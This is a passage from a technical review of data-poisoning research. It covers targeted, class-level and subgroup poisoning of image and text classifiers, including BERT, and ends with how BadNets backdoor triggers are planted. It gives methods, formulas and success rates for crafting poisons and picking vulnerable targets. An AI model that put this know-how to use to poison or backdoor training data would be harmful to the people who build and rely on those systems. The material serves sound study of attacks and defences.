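Feature collision loses almost all of its success under a limit on pixel changes, because the original attack penalised large changes but did not forbid them. One of its poisoned cat images was no longer recognisable as a cat. Its 92% success rate therefore partly reflects changes that a person could have spotted.

SGD is the small-batch gradient descent described earlier, and Adam is a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam. Their results for Convex Polytope support this, although they report its success rate with SGD as 19% in the main text and 12% in the appendix. Feature collision succeeded more often with SGD, but the difference could be due to chance. Random shifts and flips made both attacks less successful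 with either optimiser.

Dataset size mattered too, even with the poisoned share fixed at 1%. As the training set grew from 500 images with five poisons to 50,000 with 500, feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. Which attack works better therefore depends on the size of the dataset, so a percentage budget is not enough to describe an attack.

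### The common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed the test conditions so that they could compare attacks fairly. Every attack gets the same 100 random choices of target and of images to alter, and may change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. In the fine-tuning test, the victim takes a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, and retrains its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them (1%) poisoned. In the other test, the victim trains from scratch on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them (also 1%) poisoned. The attacker builds the poisons on a ResNet-18, and the victim may use a ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 or VGG11. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues also maintain a public leaderboard, which requires entrants to post their poisoned images so that others can check the results.

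| Attack | Fine-tuning, known network | Fine-tuning, unknown network | From scratch, ResNet-18 | From scratch, average of three designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 3% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 45% | 26% |

An appendix gives lower fine-tuning success rates for the first two attacks on a known network (16% and 24%), but the pattern is the same. Bullseye Polytope is dangerous when the victim builds on a network the attacker has, but nearly harmless otherwise. Gradient matching is the only one of the four attacks that often works on CIFAR-10 when the victim trains from scratch.

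These rates depend on how many images the attacker can poison. When the attacker could poison 250 of the 2,500 fine-tuning images instead of 25, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time on the known network, and Convex Polytope 49%. But 250 images is the size of an entire class in that dataset, and a real attacker may not control even 25. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 equal-sized classes, an attacker who controls 10% of one class controls only 0.01% of the images.

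The ranking also changes with the dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials and gradient matching in 32%. With only 25 trials per attack, that gap could be chance, but 44% is far above Bullseye Polytope's 3% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The 250 poisons used on TinyImageNet were 0.25% of the training set but half of the class they came from.

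Attackers who don't know the victim's network can partly compensate by building poisons on several designs at once. Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the same benchmark, and poisons built on one ResNet-18 succeeded against VGG11 in only 8% of trials. Poisons built on six networks, two of each design, succeeded against VGG11 in 35% of trials and still succeeded against ResNet-18 in 49%. The six included the victim's design, so these results show that one set of poisons can cover several known designs, but they don't test designs the attacker never considered.

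### Why small changes are fragile

A poison with faint pixel changes works by adding up thousands of tiny effects, and the attacker chooses the direction of each one for a particular set of weights. Take gradient matching, which aligns the poison's gradient with ∇A. For small changes δ to the poison's pixels, the overlap between the two gradients grows by about s(θ)·δ, where

$$s(\theta)=\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f(x,\theta),y)\big]^{\top}\nabla A(\theta)$$

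lists how much each pixel value contributes. If no value may change by more than c, the best choice is to move every one by c in the direction of its entry in s(θ), which gains c∑|s_i(θ)|. A victim who starts from different random weights has different weights θ′ throughout training. There the same poison gains

$$c\sum_i \operatorname{sign}\big(s_i(\theta)\big)\,s_i(\theta')$$

and every pixel whose entry has changed sign now works against the attacker. Suppose all the entries are about the same size. If 60% of the signs agree between the two networks, the poison keeps 20% of its best possible effect at θ′, because the 40% that disagree cancel most of the rest. If only half agree, nothing is left. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so there is plenty of room for such cancellation.

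Shifting the image by one pixel causes similar trouble, because each change then lands on the pixel next to the one it was designed for. Gradient matching therefore needed random shifts and flips while the attacker was building the poisons, to force the algorithm to find changes that work in many positions.

Poisons with larger pixel changes should be less fragile. Geiping and colleagues point out that with no pixel limit, the best poison is a copy of the target, whose gradient matches ∇A at any weights. The tighter the limit, the further the poison is from such a copy and the more it depends on details of one network.

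He, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested gradient matching in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, using a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. The attack succeeded 72.9% of the time when pixel values could change by up to 16 out of 255, 35.4% with a limit of 8, and 10.3% with a limit of 4. Cutting the number of poisons to a fifth lowered success at the limit of 16 only to 63.4%. At least in this range, an attacker gains more from larger pixel changes than from more poisons.

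Other training choices raised or lowered the success rate. It fell to 58.4% when the victim used Mix-Up, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, but rose to 82.4% with Cut-Out, which blanks out a random square in each image. Data augmentation therefore does not reliably protect against the attack. Switching from SGD to Adam raised success from 73.1% to 80.2%. When the victim used a different architecture, the rate ranged from 68.5% on MobileNetV2 to 36.2% on a vision transformer, which is built quite differently from ResNet-18.

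He and colleagues also proposed a remedy for the attacker. Ideally, the poisons should work on whichever network the victim ends up with, including the one where they work worst. That is too hard to compute, so the method looks for the worst weights close to the ones the attacker has:

$$\min_{P}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;A(\theta^{*}+v)$$

Here θ* are weights trained on the poisoned data and v is a small displacement of length at most ρ. In practice, the algorithm takes one step of length ρ in the direction that raises A fastest, computes the gradient of A there, and matches the poisons to that gradient instead. This raised the success rate from 35.4% to 48.4% at the limit of 8, and from 72.9% to 80.1% at the limit of 16.

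### The same attack in different hands

*SAGE*, the 2026 paper on cleaning training data, repeated the benchmark's procedure with 20 trials per setting. Without any defence, feature collision succeeded in 15% of fine-tuning trials at the benchmark's pixel limit of 8, and in 35% at *SAGE*'s looser limit of 22. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% at every limit. On TinyImageNet, where the victim model was trained from scratch, it succeeded in 30%. These figures agree fairly well with the benchmark's, but those for gradient matching do not.

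| Gradient matching on ResNet-18, 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned | Passes through the data | Pixel limit 8 | Pixel limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 40 | not in this test | 90% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 200 | 45% | not tested |
| He and colleagues | 160 | 35.4% | 72.9% |
| *SAGE* | 200 | 75% | 95% |

He and colleagues attribute their lower rate to longer training, and in their comparison the attack succeeded less often after 160 passes than after 40. But the networks in *SAGE* trained for 200 passes and were the easiest to poison. The standard error in *SAGE* at the limit of 8 is about 10 points, so chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the whole gap from 45% to 75%. Small differences in the code or training settings may matter, but nobody has isolated them. The attack's success rate will probably differ from one laboratory to the next.

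### Which images are vulnerable

Averages also hide large differences between targets. The most detailed evidence is in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, where the researchers tried to get each of the first 100 aeroplane images in the CIFAR-10 test set classified as each of the nine other classes. For each of these 900 tasks, they used gradient matching to poison 1% of the training set, then trained eight new networks on it for 40 passes.

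On average, 78.94% of the attempts succeeded, but few tasks were close to that average. In 528 tasks (58.67%), all eight networks gave the attacker's label, while in 157 (17.44%), at most three did. Excluding the tasks that always succeeded, the average was only about 49%.

The researchers suspected that an image is harder to poison if clean networks classify it correctly early in training and keep doing so. To measure this, they trained M networks on clean data from different random starts, for N passes each, and checked after every pass whether the network got the image right. The share of correct answers is the image's ergodic prediction accuracy:

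$$\mathrm{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}$$

In this formula, f_{m,n} is network m after pass n, y_t is the true label, and the indicator **1** equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With 100 networks and 40 passes, each CIFAR-10 image gets 4,000 checks. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a car with an EPA of 0.9988 (about five wrong answers in 4,000) and 90% of the time on another with an EPA of 0.6775. They succeeded 99% of the time on a third, which clean networks almost never recognised as a car (EPA 0.0275).

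The main experiment compared the 50 highest-EPA images in each class with the 50 lowest, using eight networks for each pairing of image and wrong label, or 72,000 attacks in all. For aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on high-EPA images and 93.83% on low-EPA ones. Attacks also succeeded more often on low-EPA images in the other nine classes. Cats and dogs, which clean networks often misclassify, were generally easy to poison.

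Some attacks on low-EPA images counted as successes even though a clean network already gave the image the attacker's label. The researchers found 1,135 such cases among the 9,000 pairs of image and label and excluded them when comparing labels. They don't mention excluding them when comparing images by EPA, but these cases can't explain the gap. A network gives each image only one label, so at most one of the nine wrong labels can match it. Excluding one such pair for every low-EPA aeroplane would lower the success rate only from 93.83% to about 93.1%.

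The fine-tuning experiments avoid the problem because they used only images that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the high-EPA images and 28.4% of the low-EPA images. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA images and 94.7% of the low-EPA images.

Poisoning more of the training set helped only a little on the hardest images. For ten high-EPA targets, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased success from 63.8% to 72.5%. For ten low-EPA targets, 0.1% was enough for 70% success. If all the poisons come from one class, as they usually do, reaching 5% means altering half of that class.

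### How far the weights have to move

EPA gives each image a single score, but success also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. For ships, attacks towards the hardest label succeeded 67% of the time and attacks towards the easiest 93%. The second measure, the poisoning distance, takes the label into account. It starts with a clean network's weights θ_c and takes a single gradient step that makes the attacker's label more likely for the target. The distance is the smallest step size that changes the prediction to that label:

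$$d=\min\{\eta>0:\; f\big(x_t,\;\theta_c-\eta\,\nabla A(\theta_c)\big)=y_a\}$$

To find the distance d, a program doubles the step size η until the prediction flips, then repeatedly halves the interval between a step that is too small and one that is large enough. The search uses no poisons, and finding all nine distances for an image takes 1.3 seconds on one network. The researchers averaged the distances over eight networks. Strictly, d is a step size rather than a distance, because the weights move by d times the length of the gradient.

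In eight of the ten classes, the label with the highest success rate had a shorter average distance than the label with the lowest. For ships, the averages were 0.085 and 0.119. The order was clearly reversed for horses, with 0.137 for the easiest label and 0.106 for the hardest. A third measure, a lower bound on the budget from the 2023 paper by Lu, Kamath and Yu, also ranked the two labels correctly in eight classes. Within each class, distances varied by 0.03 to 0.05 from image to image, more than most of the gaps between labels, so distance describes averages better than it predicts a single attack.

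EPA separates the extremes well but is less useful for ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, though it was −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope. EPA failed on TinyImageNet, where in one test gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of attempts against high-EPA images and 25.0% against low-EPA ones, the reverse of the expected order. The researchers attribute this to the small number of training images per class, 500, which leaves predictions unstable during training.

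### What an average success rate leaves out

The researchers conclude that average success rates overstate the threat, and recommend testing attacks on the images hardest to poison. This makes sense if the attacker can't choose the image. Geiping and colleagues imagine someone who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag. If networks trained on clean data consistently recognise that bag, the attack's success rate is probably nearer 47% than the 79% average for aeroplanes, though even 47% should worry the scanner's owner.

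An attacker who can choose among many images can train clean networks, pick a target with a low EPA, and expect to succeed nine times out of ten. This is the worst case for a defender, so testing only on the images that are hardest to attack would overstate the network's safety. A successful attack on the car with an EPA of 0.0275 does little extra harm, because the network would probably have misclassified that image anyway, but it still lets the attacker choose which wrong label the network gives.

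Clean networks classify some vulnerable images correctly and with high confidence. In one test, finished clean networks classified a group of aeroplanes with an EPA of 0.925 correctly, with an average confidence of 99.99%. Attacks that tried to get them classified as birds succeeded 90.5% of the time. For aeroplanes with an EPA of 0.9955, the success rate was 46.8%, even though the finished networks were slightly less confident about them. A defender who looked only at the finished network would consider both groups safe, and would need the training history to find out which images an attacker could easily flip.

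## Poisoning one class or one subgroup

An attacker who wants a luggage scanner to miss every knife, not just the one in a particular bag, has to spoil its predictions for a whole class. This is harder because the poisons have to work on test pictures the attacker has never seen, and because every clean picture of a knife in the training data counteracts them by training the network to recognise knives.

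### Relabelling part of a class

The simplest attack changes only labels. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Suppose an attacker relabels 1,500 of the dogs as cats, which is 30% of the dogs and 3% of the training set.

If the network can't tell the relabelled dogs from the others, the best it can do is give every dog the same probability q of being a cat. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the training label. With a share p of the dogs relabelled, the average loss on dogs is therefore

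$$-\,p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at q = p. With p = 30%, the network gives "cat" a probability of 30% and "dog" 70%, so it still answers "dog" every time. This ideal classifier ignores the attack until the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones, and then gets every dog wrong. That takes more than 2,500 relabelled dogs, or half the class and 5% of the whole set. An attacker who can only add pictures needs more than 5,000 mislabelled dogs, because all the correct labels are still there (ε = 10%, λ = 9.1%).

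Real networks start to misclassify the poisoned class at a lower poisoning rate, but they misclassify only part of it. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. With 30% of the dogs relabelled as cats, a network classified roughly 30% of the test dogs as cats and handled the other classes as before. For another pair of classes, they varied the relabelled share, p, from 0 to 100%, and the share of wrong predictions stayed close to p throughout. The table applies this pattern to the dogs, assuming that the network would otherwise classify every dog correctly.

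| Dogs relabelled | Share of the class | Share of the whole set (λ) | Test dogs wrong, ideal classifier | Test dogs wrong, fully fitted network | Fall in overall accuracy, fully fitted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 1% | none | about 10% | 1 point |
| 1,500 | 30% | 3% | none | about 30% | 3 points |
| 2,500 | 50% | 5% | tie | about 50% | 5 points |
| 3,500 | 70% | 7% | all | about 70% | 7 points |

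Most predictions flip only when the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones among similar pictures. Below that point, the damage depends on how many of these similar pictures, or neighbours, influence each prediction. A rule that copies the label of the most similar training picture is wrong 30% of the time when 30% of the labels are wrong. A vote among the 11 most similar pictures would be wrong only about 8% of the time, because six or more of them would need wrong labels. Nakkiran and Bansal proved that the single-neighbour rule reproduces label errors at this rate, and their experiments suggest that fully fitted networks behave similarly. The pattern disappears if training stops before the network has fitted the wrong labels.

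The errors also stay mostly within the group the attacker mislabels. In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal labelled images only as "animal" or "object", then changed the label of 30% of the training cats to "object". The network called about 30% of the test cats objects but made few such mistakes on other animals, although no image had been labelled "cat". They conjecture that this holds for any group that the same kind of network could learn to recognise from the same amount of data. A simpler network that couldn't reliably tell cats from dogs did not confine the errors to cats. If the conjecture is right, an attacker can damage a group much smaller than a class, using fewer wrong labels than an attack on the whole class would need. If the same wrong labels were scattered at random over the whole dataset, correct labels would outnumber them everywhere.

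### Making each wrong label count for more

In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2020) changed the images as well as the labels. In their experiments, the trainer starts with a working network and retrains all its layers on a small new dataset that includes the poisoned images. The attacker needs to know the network's design and starting weights.

They studied two goals. In one, the network should put every picture into a single "supplanter" class s. In the other, it should fail on one "victim" class v and still recognise the rest. In terms of the attacker's objective J, the goals amount to making these quantities large:

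$$J_{\text{supplanter}}(\theta)=-\operatorname*{avg}_{x}\;\ell\big(f(x,\theta),s\big)$$

$$J_{\text{victim}}(\theta)=\operatorname*{avg}_{x\in v}\;\ell\big(f(x,\theta),v\big)-\operatorname*{avg}_{x\notin v}\;\ell\big(f(x,\theta),y\big)$$

Solving either problem directly would mean following the effect of each pixel through training, so Zhao and Lao use a shortcut based on logits, the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities. Take a picture of a frog, with true class o, and let z_k(x) be its logit for class k. The attack repeatedly changes the pixels by a small step η:

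$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\big[\kappa\,z_s(x)-z_o(x)\big]\Big)$$

Each step raises the frog score and lowers the score for the supplanter class, say deer, and κ sets the balance between the two. The attacker stops when a step no longer does both, and labels the result "deer".

Making the picture look less like a deer increases the loss on its false label. When the frog score is far above the others, the loss on a frog labelled "deer" is about z_o − z_s, so with κ = 1, the value in the experiments, the steps make that loss as large as they can. Training might have to close a gap of 5 between the two scores before the network classifies an ordinary mislabelled frog as a deer, and a gap of 20 for a crafted one. Zhao and Lao expected fitting such pictures to push the boundary of the deer class outwards as far as possible.

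Lowering accuracy on one class alone takes more care, because poisoned pictures from a single class tend to lower accuracy on the others too. So the attacker takes equal numbers of pictures from every class. The attacker alters those from the victim class as described above and gives them a wrong label. The other pictures keep their correct labels, but the attacker changes their pixels to raise the score of their own class, which helps preserve accuracy on those classes.

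Zhao and Lao score the attacks class by class. The change-to-target rate is the rise in the share of pictures that the network assigns to the supplanter class. The change-from-target rate is the fall in the share of a class that the network classifies correctly. The published change-to-target rates for ten-class datasets start near 10%, the share any one class would get without an attack, so they seem to be total shares rather than rises.

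The largest effects come from retraining a network on only one crafted picture. On MNIST, this raised the error rate to 71% or 86%, depending on the picture, and the network labelled 80% or 86% of the digits as "4". On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 20% to about 70%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.87% to 6.73%, with a change-to-target rate of 85.6%. These figures show how easily one picture can wreck a trained network, but they are a poor guide to its effect in a real dataset, because the retraining included no clean pictures to counteract it.

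A fairer test on CIFAR-10 mixed poisons into a retraining set of 1,000 pictures. When poisons made up 10% of the set (λ = 10%, ε = 11.1%), crafted poisons raised the error rate from about 19% to 36%, while ordinary pictures relabelled as the supplanter class left it at 20%. When poisons made up half the set (λ = 50%, ε = 100%), the error rate was 55% with crafted poisons and 30% with relabelled pictures.

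Plain relabelling also had little effect in the main test on a victim class, where the attacker wanted trucks labelled as aeroplanes. At λ = 50%, it lowered accuracy on trucks by 8 percentage points, compared with 51 for the crafted attack. But the trainer used a very low learning rate (the step size α in the training formula), and an appendix gives results for other rates.

| Learning rate | Fall in truck accuracy, plain relabelling | Fall in truck accuracy, crafted poisons |
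|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 4.5 points | 27.8 points |
| 0.00001 | 8.0 points | 51.1 points |
| 0.00004 | 25.5 points | 66.6 points |
| 0.0001 | 41.3 points | 65.9 points |

Relabelling probably looked weak because the network had little time to learn the wrong labels. Twenty passes through 1,000 images in batches of 128 are only 160 training steps, and at the lowest learning rates each step is tiny. Crafting helps most at those rates because its larger losses keep changing the weights for longer.

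The number of mislabelled trucks still matters. If the clean pictures were spread evenly over the classes, λ was also the percentage of trucks with wrong labels, so at λ = 50% about 50 trucks were mislabelled and 50 were labelled correctly. Truck accuracy fell by 7.9, 15.8, 28.6 and 38.1 points at λ = 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. These figures nearly match the pattern Nakkiran and Bansal found. Crafting seems to have made a brief retraining as damaging as fitting the wrong labels fully, at least at this learning rate.

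The damage mostly stayed within the victim class. In the test where accuracy on trucks fell by 51 points, no other class lost more than 5.3, and accuracy on aeroplanes rose by 7. Averaged over the ten equally sized classes, accuracy fell by about 5.5 points.

On ImageNet, Zhao and Lao added 100 poisoned pictures to 1,000 clean ones (ε = 10%) and lowered accuracy on the victim class by 62 points, while accuracy on most other classes changed little. But 1,000 pictures spread evenly over 1,000 classes would include only one from the victim class, so a few mislabeled pictures could outnumber it. A 10% budget would be far weaker against the full dataset, where each class has about a thousand pictures.

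### Altering every picture of a class

An attacker who can alter every picture in a class doesn't need any wrong labels. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, developed such a method for people who don't want companies to train on their photographs. It adds faint noise that makes each picture easier to fit. With f′ as a surrogate network, δ as the noise and no pixel value changing by more than 8 out of 255, the method solves

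$$\min_{\theta}\;\operatorname*{avg}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f'(x+\delta,\theta),y\big)\Big]$$

by alternating a few training steps with steps that adjust the noise. Both minimisations lower the loss, unlike an adversarial example, which raises it. The noise can be one pattern shared by the whole class or a different pattern for each picture.

If every training image of a bird carries the same faint pattern, the network can fit the label "bird" by detecting that pattern. Once the loss on birds is close to zero, their gradients are too small for the network to learn features such as beaks or wings. Test birds don't have the pattern, so the network assigns them to other classes. It learns those other classes normally because their training images are unchanged.

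Huang and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, altering all 5,000 training images of birds, or 10% of the training set. When all the bird images shared one noise pattern, the network misclassified almost all the test images of birds. Separate noise for each image also worked, but less completely. The network learned the other nine classes almost as well as before and didn't start labelling their images as birds. They also altered the aeroplane, car, ship and truck images together, using noise made from ImageNet images. The network failed on all four classes but not on the other six.

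The method was also tested on a face-recognition network trained to identify more than 10,000 people. The network recognised the 50 people whose training photographs carried the noise only 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. If each person counts equally, this lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.3 points. The network's features still worked fairly well for deciding whether two photographs of these 50 people showed the same person, because the network had learned to compare faces in general from the unaltered photographs.

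The attack works only if the attacker alters nearly every picture in the class. Any clean bird pictures left in the training set still have a high loss, so the network learns from them what birds look like, and the altered ones do little to prevent this. Relabelling half the birds makes about half the predictions wrong but requires 2,500 visibly wrong labels, whereas adding the noise to all 5,000 pictures makes nearly all the predictions wrong and leaves the labels correct.

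### Attacking a subgroup

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, targeted smaller groups. Their attacker can only add examples to the training data. The attacker doesn't know the existing data, but has a separate dataset from the same distribution and usually knows the network's design.

If the data have annotations such as age or occupation, the attacker can choose a subgroup by picking everyone who matches a description. Otherwise, the attacker trains a surrogate network, reduces its feature vectors for the examples to a few dimensions, and uses a standard algorithm to cluster them into, for example, 100 groups. For a chosen subgroup with m training members, the attacker adds rm more members from the separate dataset, all with the same wrong label. Since r is relative to the subgroup, the usual budget for N clean training examples is ε = rm/N.

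Let f be the classifier trained on clean data, f_P the one trained with the poisons, and G the subgroup. The attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage:

$$\text{target}=\Pr\big[f_P(x)\ne y\mid x\in G\big]-\Pr\big[f(x)\ne y\mid x\in G\big]$$

$$\text{collateral}=\Pr\big[f_P(x)\ne y\mid x\notin G\big]-\Pr\big[f(x)\ne y\mid x\notin G\big]$$

The test examples are new, so a successful attack has to generalise to members of the subgroup that the attacker has never seen.

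The next table covers four datasets: CIFAR-10, UTKFace (photographs of faces, classified as male or female), IMDB (film reviews) and UCI Adult (census records, used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000). Each damage figure is an average over the five worst-hit clusters.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Target damage, r = 1 | Target damage, r = 2 | Collateral damage, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
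| CIFAR-10, small network from scratch | 80.3% | 32.7 points | 48.0 points | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 with all layers fine-tuned | 86.3% | 61.6 points | 62.7 points | 1.3 points |
| UTKFace, VGG-16 with only the last layer trained | 84.6% | 13.2 points | 33.5 points | 0.3 points |
| UTKFace, VGG-16 with all layers fine-tuned | 96.3% | 38.5 points | 43.2 points | 2.9 points |
| IMDB, BERT with only the last layers fine-tuned | 88.9% | 2.9 points | 6.1 points | −0.3 points |
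| IMDB, BERT with all its blocks fine-tuned | 91.3% | 12.9 points | 30.3 points | 0.5 points |
| UCI Adult, small network | 83.7% | 34.3 points | 36.7 points | 1.4 points |

The attacks used few poisons. Adding 126 poisoned pictures to 25,000 clean ones (ε = 0.5%) cut accuracy on the worst-hit CIFAR-10 cluster by 74 percentage points. But a cluster of that size has only about 50 test pictures, so its measured accuracy is noisy, and picking the worst of many noisy results makes the attack look stronger than it is on a typical cluster. These figures apply to an attacker who can choose an easy target.

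The attack would barely lower overall accuracy. The five worst-hit clusters for the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network averaged 181 training pictures, or 0.7% of the data, so losing 61.6 points of accuracy on one of them lowers the total by under half a point. Collateral damage accounts for more of the fall, adding about 1.3 points.

Clusters were usually easier to attack than annotated groups. Clustering CIFAR-10 by raw pixels gave a target damage of 18.7 points on the five worst-hit clusters, but clustering by the network's last layer gave 32.7. This fits the idea that the effect of wrong labels spreads through groups that the network can distinguish. When the attacker clustered with a different network from the trainer's, most subgroups lost only 15 to 16 points. Annotated groups can still be vulnerable. In the census data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell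 from 91.4% to 76.7% at r = 2.

Optimising the poisons' pixels helped only against the smaller network. For ten UTKFace subgroups at r = 1, with only the last layer trained, plain wrong labels did 8.4 points of damage and poisons built with influence functions did 38.6. Building one set of these poisons took over five hours. A faster method that ignores curvature took about 40 seconds and did 15.5 points of damage, but it did less damage than plain wrong labels when every layer was trained.

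Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learners are always vulnerable to subgroup poisoning. Suppose N training examples fall into k separate subgroups, and the learner gives each subgroup whichever label is more common there. The smallest subgroup has at most N/k members. Adding a copy of each member with the opposite label produces a tie, and nothing in the data shows which labels are genuine. With 25,000 examples and 100 subgroups, 250 poisoned examples are enough (ε = 1%).

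Real networks only partly fit this description, and no subgroup in the experiments fell to zero accuracy even at r = 2. But the argument shows why automatic cleaning is unreliable, since the learner lacks information that a person checking the labels has. One defence, TRIM, repeatedly removes the training examples with the highest loss. It eliminated all the damage to one UTKFace subgroup, but the damage to another rose from 24 to 26 points. Once a network has started to fit the wrong labels, the correctly labelled examples have the higher loss, so TRIM may remove those instead.

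### Why some subgroups resist

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how many poisoned training points it takes to make a classifier misclassify half of a subgroup. They attacked over 12,000 subgroups in artificial two-dimensional datasets and 2,736 in the census data. All their classifiers were linear, so each used one straight boundary for the whole dataset.

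Neither a subgroup's size nor the clean classifier's accuracy on it said much about how hard it was to attack. The best predictor was a difference in loss. Let θ_c be the clean weights and θ_t the weights that get at least half of the subgroup wrong at the lowest cost on the clean data D. The difference is

$$\Delta=\mathcal{L}(D,\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}(D,\theta_c)$$

A short calculation shows why it matters. Training on N clean examples and the poisons P prefers θ_t to θ_c only if the poisons gain more from the move than the clean data lose:

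$$\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\Big[\ell\big(f(x,\theta_c),y\big)-\ell\big(f(x,\theta_t),y\big)\Big]\;>\;N\Delta$$

If each poisoned point can gain at most g, the budget ε must exceed Δ/g. Δ is small for a subgroup off to one side of the data, because the boundary can move across it without affecting other points, and large for a subgroup in the middle of its class, because the boundary can't reach it without misclassifying its neighbours.

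In the artificial datasets, the difficulty of attacking a subgroup varied widely. Where the two classes overlapped, most subgroups were easy to attack, and in one such dataset the hardest example needed ε = 3.5%. In a dataset with well-separated classes, the examples needed between just over 5% and almost 36%. The number of poisons needed also depends on which weights they are designed to lead training to. For one subgroup, attacks aimed at low-cost weights succeeded with 87 poisons, while those aimed at high-cost weights needed 647.

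The groups at risk are harder to describe in everyday terms. In the census data, low earners were often easier to attack if many people with the same description earned more than $50,000, since those people's data had already shifted the decision boundary in the direction the attacker wanted. But attacks on two very similar groups of female clerical workers, differing only in their recorded relationship status, needed poisoning budgets of 2% and 7%. Rose and colleagues couldn't find a description that predicted vulnerability in general.

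### Larger models and local damage

A network with more weights can bend its boundary around a subgroup and leave the neighbours alone, which should make Δ smaller. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, tested whether larger models are in fact easier to poison in this way. They ran 1,626 attacks on annotated subgroups in three datasets, using several sizes of model for each:

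- the census data, with logistic regression and small networks of different widths and depths
- CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not, with four versions of the language model BERT
- CelebA, photographs of celebrities that the model classifies as male or female, with ResNets of 11, 26 and 45 million weights

Their attacker relabels existing members of the subgroup instead of adding new ones. The ratio of wrong to correct labels in the subgroup after the attack is r, so r = 1 means relabelling half the subgroup and r = 2 means two thirds.

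At r = 1, average target damage was 82% higher for the largest model than for the smallest on the census data, 27% higher on the comments, and no higher on the photographs. At r = 2, it was 89%, 45% and 22% higher. After poisoning at r = 2, the largest BERT model was less accurate than the smallest on 21 of 32 subgroups, and the largest ResNet was less accurate than the smallest on 6 of 8, so the greater damage isn't explained by larger models usually starting with higher accuracy and having more to lose. The evidence from photographs is the weakest because it covers few subgroups and only a fourfold range of model sizes.

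Model size mattered most for medium-sized subgroups. One consisted of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists. Relabelling two thirds of them, or 0.08% of the training set, lowered accuracy on such comments by 2 points in the smallest BERT model and by 82 points in a larger one. Accuracy on the largest subgroups fell by about the same amount in all models. The smallest subgroups were barely affected, with average drops of 4 points in the comments and 9 in the photographs.

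That last result can still be consistent with the majority argument, even though two thirds of the labels in those small subgroups were wrong, because a network doesn't necessarily learn an annotated group separately from the rest of the data. One CelebA subgroup contained 226 older, slim, beardless people with blond hair and pale skin. A network learning to tell men from women probably processes their pictures much like those of thousands of other people in the dataset whose labels are correct, so correct labels still outnumber wrong ones among similar pictures.

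In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta and colleagues found that larger subgroups tended to be damaged more, while Rose and colleagues found no strong link with size. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Relabelling two thirds of a subgroup takes 209 wrong labels when it has 314 members and 3,694 when it has 5,541, so the larger subgroups in *Fragile Giants* also received far more poison. Rose and colleagues instead counted the poisoned examples needed to do a fixed amount of damage, and they used linear classifiers, whose decision boundaries cannot curve around a small group.

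## Backdoor triggers: how they are planted and what they achieve

Measuring accuracy separately for each class or subgroup can reveal an attack that lowers accuracy on one of them, but it usually doesn't reveal a backdoor, because a backdoor takes effect only when an input contains the trigger.

### The basic attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced the method on which most later attacks build. The attacker picks a label y_a, a pattern p and a mask m, which is 1 on the pixels the pattern will cover and 0 elsewhere. Stamping the pattern on an image x gives

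$$T(x)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker stamps some training images from other classes, labels them y_a, and puts them in the training set. The victim then trains as usual. The stamped images may show anything from frogs to trucks, and the pattern is all they share, so detecting it is an easy way to fit their labels. At test time, the attacker stamps the same pattern on a new image and the network answers y_a. The attack success rate normally covers images from all the other classes, but some attackers care about only one source class, such as stop signs, and then it covers that class alone.

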